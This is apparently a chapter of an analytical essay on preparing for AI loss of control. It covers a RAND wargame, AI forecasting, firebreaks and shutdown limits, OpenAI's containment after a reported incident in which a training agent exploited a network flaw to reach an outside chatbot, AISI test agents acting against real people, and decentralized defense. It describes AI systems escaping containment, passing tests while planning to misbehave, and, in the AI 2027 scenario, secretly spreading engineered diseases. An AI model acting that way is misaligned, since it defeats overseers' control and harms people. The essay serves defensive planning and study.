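Easterly's council would pass its worst findings to the president's advisers. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) describes an exercise in which players took the parts of the cabinet-level officials who advise the president on national security and responded to an imaginary loss of control over AI. RAND ran the exercise, called Robot Insurgency, four times over two months beginning in spring 2025, for two hours each time. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former government officials and the rest were analysts. Eleven of the officials played in the same run.

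The players first heard about a huge cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems that had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knew who was behind it. In the second half, set a week later, they learned that AI agents had acted on their own. The agents were spreading through computer systems worldwide and taking over factories. They did not communicate, and nobody knew their motives.

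The players' preferred response depended on whom they blamed. If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to prevent further Chinese moves, perhaps around Taiwan. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted China's immediate help to lock down networks. The United States could hardly mobilize against China and work closely with it at the same time.

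Because of this, the players settled on measures that made sense whoever was responsible: strengthening the cyberdefenses of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centers that the attacker might have compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. In the second half, players in every run also wanted to strike back at the agents but weren't sure how. Their ideas ranged from cutting off one infected data center to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which destroy electronics.

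The players found many gaps in the government's preparations. They had no good list of the infrastructure to unplug first, and they doubted that the government could shut down selected machines without a much wider shutdown. Any such effort would need help from the companies that make and run the machines, and some of those companies are foreign. Players in one run noted that the agents would probably have compromised the communications networks needed to organize a response. In two runs, players disagreed about whether to encourage civilians to destroy dangerous machines, because civilians might also wreck equipment needed for recovery.

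The exercise is better evidence of how unprepared the government was than of whether officials would believe a warning, which was the main difficulty in Israel in 1973 and 2023. The organizers told the players that AI agents were responsible, so nobody had to be convinced. Even so, many players thought an effective response might be nearly impossible once the agents had spread so widely.

### AI as a forecaster

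AI might also help to give warning. *Applying AI to Strategic Warning* (Balakrishnan, Knack and Clancy, 2025), a report from the Special Competitive Studies Project in Washington and Britain's Alan Turing Institute, examined how well AI could help intelligence services anticipate events such as wars and coups. It found that no AI system could yet do this reliably, but it identified two promising uses. AI could track signs of conflict across far more data than people can read, and it could quickly work out what might follow a sudden shock, especially in places that intelligence services seldom watch.

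Balakrishnan and colleagues also identified two obstacles. Wars and coups are rare and the records inconsistent, so a model has little to learn from. Individuals' decisions are also hard to predict because they can be impulsive or deliberately hidden. The Arab Spring uprisings began in late 2010 after a Tunisian fruit seller set himself on fire. Balakrishnan and colleagues recommend better shared data and a set of specialized models. They want analysts to compare the models' results and treat them as data points, not as finished intelligence.

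AI systems have since become much better at forecasting. By 2026, the best did about as well as professional forecasters in contests on the forecasting platform Metaculus.

Skill at forecasting contests may not carry over to warning of rare attacks. One common measure, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster who says 60% when the true chance is 50% scores worse, by 0.01 on average, than one who gives the true chance. Saying 0.1% when the true chance is 1% worsens the average score by only 0.000081. But a defender who underestimates the risk of an attack tenfold may wrongly decide that an alert isn't justified.

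An AI forecaster also needs someone to write the questions. It could estimate the chance of a suicide hijacking only after a person or another AI had thought to ask about one. AI could suggest thousands of questions, but someone would still have to choose which answers deserved attention.

Relying on AI for warning creates a new dependence. Balakrishnan and colleagues note that human analysts' assessments are easy to explain and that it is clear who is accountable for them. A government that dismissed its analysts would lose these advantages, along with a check on the AI. The forecasting system might also have the same blind spots as the system it monitored, or be misaligned itself.

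A monitor can also be off without leaders knowing, as probably happened in Israel in 1973 and 2023. To prevent this, operators could feed harmless test signals into a monitoring system at random times and investigate whenever it fails to respond.

### Planning to be surprised

In *Surprise Attack*, Richard Betts applied the history of surprise to NATO, whose plans for defending West Germany depended on mobilizing after a warning. He expected NATO governments to hesitate, because the evidence would be ambiguous and mobilizing might provoke the Soviet Union. He advised planners to assume that surprise would succeed and to prepare forces that could withstand the first attack.

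Nuclear forces are the clearest example of this kind of planning. In the 1950s, American bombers were concentrated at bases that a sudden attack might have destroyed. Albert Wohlstetter, Roberta Wohlstetter's husband and a colleague at RAND, became known for studying this weakness. The United States came to rely on bombers, missiles in hardened underground silos, and submarines hidden at sea.

Nikita Lalwani, in an interview with 80,000 Hours, defines a *secure second strike* as a state's ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack. This requires that a substantial part of the state's forces would survive any attack the enemy could make. If two rivals both have this ability, a first strike by either would be suicidal. Even an attacker that achieved complete surprise would gain little from it.

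In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) draw on this history to discuss the competition between states to develop AI. They want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and prepare defenses against rivals' AI-enabled weapons. They present this as a way to avoid disaster whichever course the technology takes, but do not propose slowing its progress.

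The nuclear comparison only partly fits a misaligned AI. Such a system may have no country to lose and no fear of punishment, so a threat to retaliate might not deter it. Survivability still limits the harm, and it gives a system that weighs its chances less reason to attempt a takeover that would probably fail.

Survivable forces also depend on assumptions about the enemy. A submarine is safe only if the enemy can't find it, and *The Standstill Conundrum* (2021) warns that new sensors and data analysis may make submarines and mobile missiles detectable. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that nuclear rivals kept their forces safe partly because weapons improved slowly enough for the other side to adapt. If AI progresses rapidly, they might not have time to adapt. Against an adversary that is good at finding things, concealment protects less well than physical separation, as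 with a water pump that people can operate by hand.

### Limiting what one failure can reach

Brian Jackson, also of RAND, recommends measures close to those the RAND players wanted regardless of who was to blame. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson 2026) starts from the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents." Perrow argued that in complicated systems, separate failures can combine in ways no designer foresaw. If the parts also depend closely on one another and leave little slack, the trouble spreads before anyone understands it. Jackson expects AI agents to cause such accidents regularly, because people are adding them to systems that are already complicated and closely linked, with little slack.

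Jackson compares AI incidents to fires and recommends firebreaks. A company can restrict what an agent can access and cap how many actions it takes per hour. If an agent mistakenly starts entering thousands of orders for a part, the cap gives someone time to notice. Jackson also recommends switches that halt an agent and ways to keep essential services running without AI. A person who lets an agent manage their money should also keep a separate account that the agent cannot access.

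A simple formula shows how limits and rapid shutdown work together. If each action can do only a limited amount of harm, the total harm is at most:

*H* = *nrth*

Here *n* is the number of copies of the agent, *r* is the number of actions each can take per second, *t* is the number of seconds until people stop them, and *h* is the greatest harm one action can do. Suppose 10,000 agents each take one action per second. They would take 90 million actions if people stopped them after two and a half hours, but 350,000 if people stopped them after 35 seconds. Limiting each agent to one action per minute would reduce the 350,000 to about 6,000.

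The formula shows why defenders need to limit several things at once. Rapid shutdown helps little if *h* is enormous, as when a single action could release a dangerous model to the public. Tighter limits on speed and access also make agents less useful, so companies will be tempted to relax them.

Shutting down the right system can be difficult too. Many customers may share a data center, and Jackson points out that operators may be unable to tell which customer's AI is causing trouble. They would then have to choose between letting it run and cutting off every customer. Firefighters have clear authority to cut the power to a burning building, but local officials may have to negotiate before disconnecting a data center that is disrupting the power grid. Jackson wants officials to settle such questions before an emergency.

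Recovery requires similar preparation, because a fallback that nobody has tried may fail. The hospital with the 67-hour computer outage discovered this when its repaired system would not restart. Infrastructure operators should therefore practice running without AI, even though keeping the older methods available costs money.

Most of these measures work even when nobody knows who or what caused an incident, which is their main advantage over a military response. They can also save more than they cost. If AI brings a country 100 units of benefit a year and does 102 units of harm, reducing the harm by 5% turns a loss of 2 units into a gain of about 3. But a company may not want to spend money on protection if it expects trouble to reach it through less careful companies, so governments may need to set common requirements.

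Jackson deliberately leaves out the most extreme scenarios, such as human extinction. He argues that companies and countries can benefit from managing AI accidents better than their rivals, but he assumes that they survive long enough to learn from those accidents.

### OpenAI's measures after the pause

Some of these defenses were tested early, on September 20, 2026, when an agent working on a training task used a flaw in OpenAI's network settings to send questions to an outside chatbot. A Japanese news article, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), gives a timeline based on OpenAI's reports. The monitoring system detected the behavior within 15 minutes, and a person began examining it three minutes after that. Staff stopped the job two and a half hours later. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1 while it investigated.

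In October, Campbell (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* that the company would no longer let its most advanced models use the internet during training. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, describes a broader approach that divides a model's development into research, use by employees, and release to the public, with different protections at each stage.

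During research, OpenAI relies mainly on containment, because it does not yet trust training alone to prevent harm. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI uses three nested barriers: restrictions on what each program may do, separate virtual computers, and a boundary that cuts all the machines off from the internet. Teams of its strongest models continually try to break through these barriers. If monitoring finds that a model has reached the internet, the system automatically stops the job and calls the security staff.

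OpenAI's central control system can halt a job's output within 35 seconds of an order. It acts on the computers that run the models, so it works even if a researcher forgot to build a stop function into a program. The models' output also stops if the control system itself fails.

These are sensible improvements, but the 35 seconds start only once someone has decided to stop. If most of the two and a half hours in September was spent deciding, a faster switch would have saved little time. The automatic stop helps more, but only with the kind of behavior OpenAI has set the system to recognize.

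Containment, the defense that depends least on foresight, also becomes much weaker before public release, when employees start to use a model in their work. The model can then reach systems that could help it escape control, including the internet, the company's internal messages and source code, and the model's own infrastructure. OpenAI still monitors the model, but depends more on tests showing that it behaves well. A model that recognizes tests could pass them and misbehave after gaining this access.

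On September 28, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to document the safety of a major reinforcement-learning run before continuing it. In reinforcement learning, a model improves by trying tasks and receiving rewards. Ideally the document would be a *safety case*, a structured argument from evidence like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls this an aspiration and admits that AI is harder to analyze. Developers writing a safety case have to state their assumptions, which lets others challenge them, but they can't state assumptions that nobody has noticed.

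Even organizations that specialize in testing AI have needed such measures. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) recounts that agents in one of its own cyberattack tests took sustained action against real people. AISI had given the agents internet access so that they would have the same tools as a real attacker. After the incident, it paused its riskiest tests, restricted internet access, added real-time monitoring and reconsidered the tests' design. By October 1 it was ready to resume most of the paused tests.

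### Many defenders instead of one

OpenAI's barriers all belong to one company, so one mistaken belief within the company could weaken several at once. *Decentralized defense* is protection by many independent defenders and hardened systems instead of one central authority. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argued for it in *My techno-optimism* (2023). He wants people to favor technologies that help defenders more than attackers, such as secure software, protection against airborne disease and tools for judging disputed claims. These can protect people without requiring them to trust one government or company with overwhelming power.

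The history of surprise supports part of this case. Israel had one official estimate in 1973, and a wrong assumption in one office left the whole country unprepared. Defenders who use different methods are less likely to make the same mistake.

But separate defenses also leave the warning signs divided among organizations. OpenAI and Hugging Face each lacked information the other had. One remedy is to share incident reports while keeping the defenses separate. Jackson suggests a public reporting scheme for AI misbehavior, modeled on the American "See Something, Say Something" campaign against terrorism, although he acknowledges that the public's reports in that campaign had limited accuracy and value.

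Separate organizations may also be less independent than they look. Jackson mentions the CrowdStrike incident of 2024, in which one security company's mistake disrupted many of its customers. An AI that found a flaw in such a widely used product could use it against thousands of defenders.

MIRI's view of superintelligence implies a more serious objection, that a superintelligence could defeat the defenders one by one, or attack them all at once and leave no time for recovery. In one ending of *AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in 2025, AI secretly infects most people with engineered diseases and then makes the diseases deadly. Buterin replied in *My response to AI 2027* (2025) that the scenario lets the leading AI become vastly more powerful while everyone else's defenses hardly improve. He thinks people in such an advanced world would also have much better air filtering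 and disease detection.

Whether Buterin is right depends largely on how soon defenders get strong AI and how quickly they can act on its ideas. The Hugging Face case is discouraging because, according to 日本時事新聞, the intruder was mainly an internal research model that OpenAI did not plan to release, so Hugging Face could not have used the same model to defend itself. How quickly defenders can act depends on the kind of attack. They can distribute a software fix within hours, but installing air filters in millions of buildings would take years.

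Decentralization also helps with some dangers and makes others worse. Suppose 100 defenders each have an independent 90% chance of resisting an attack. An attacker that must defeat all of them, for example to shut down 100 separate water systems, has almost no chance of succeeding. But if it needs to defeat only one, for example to steal a dangerous model that all 100 store, it has a 99.997% chance. A country should therefore have many independent water systems and emergency services, but keep its most dangerous AI models in very few places.
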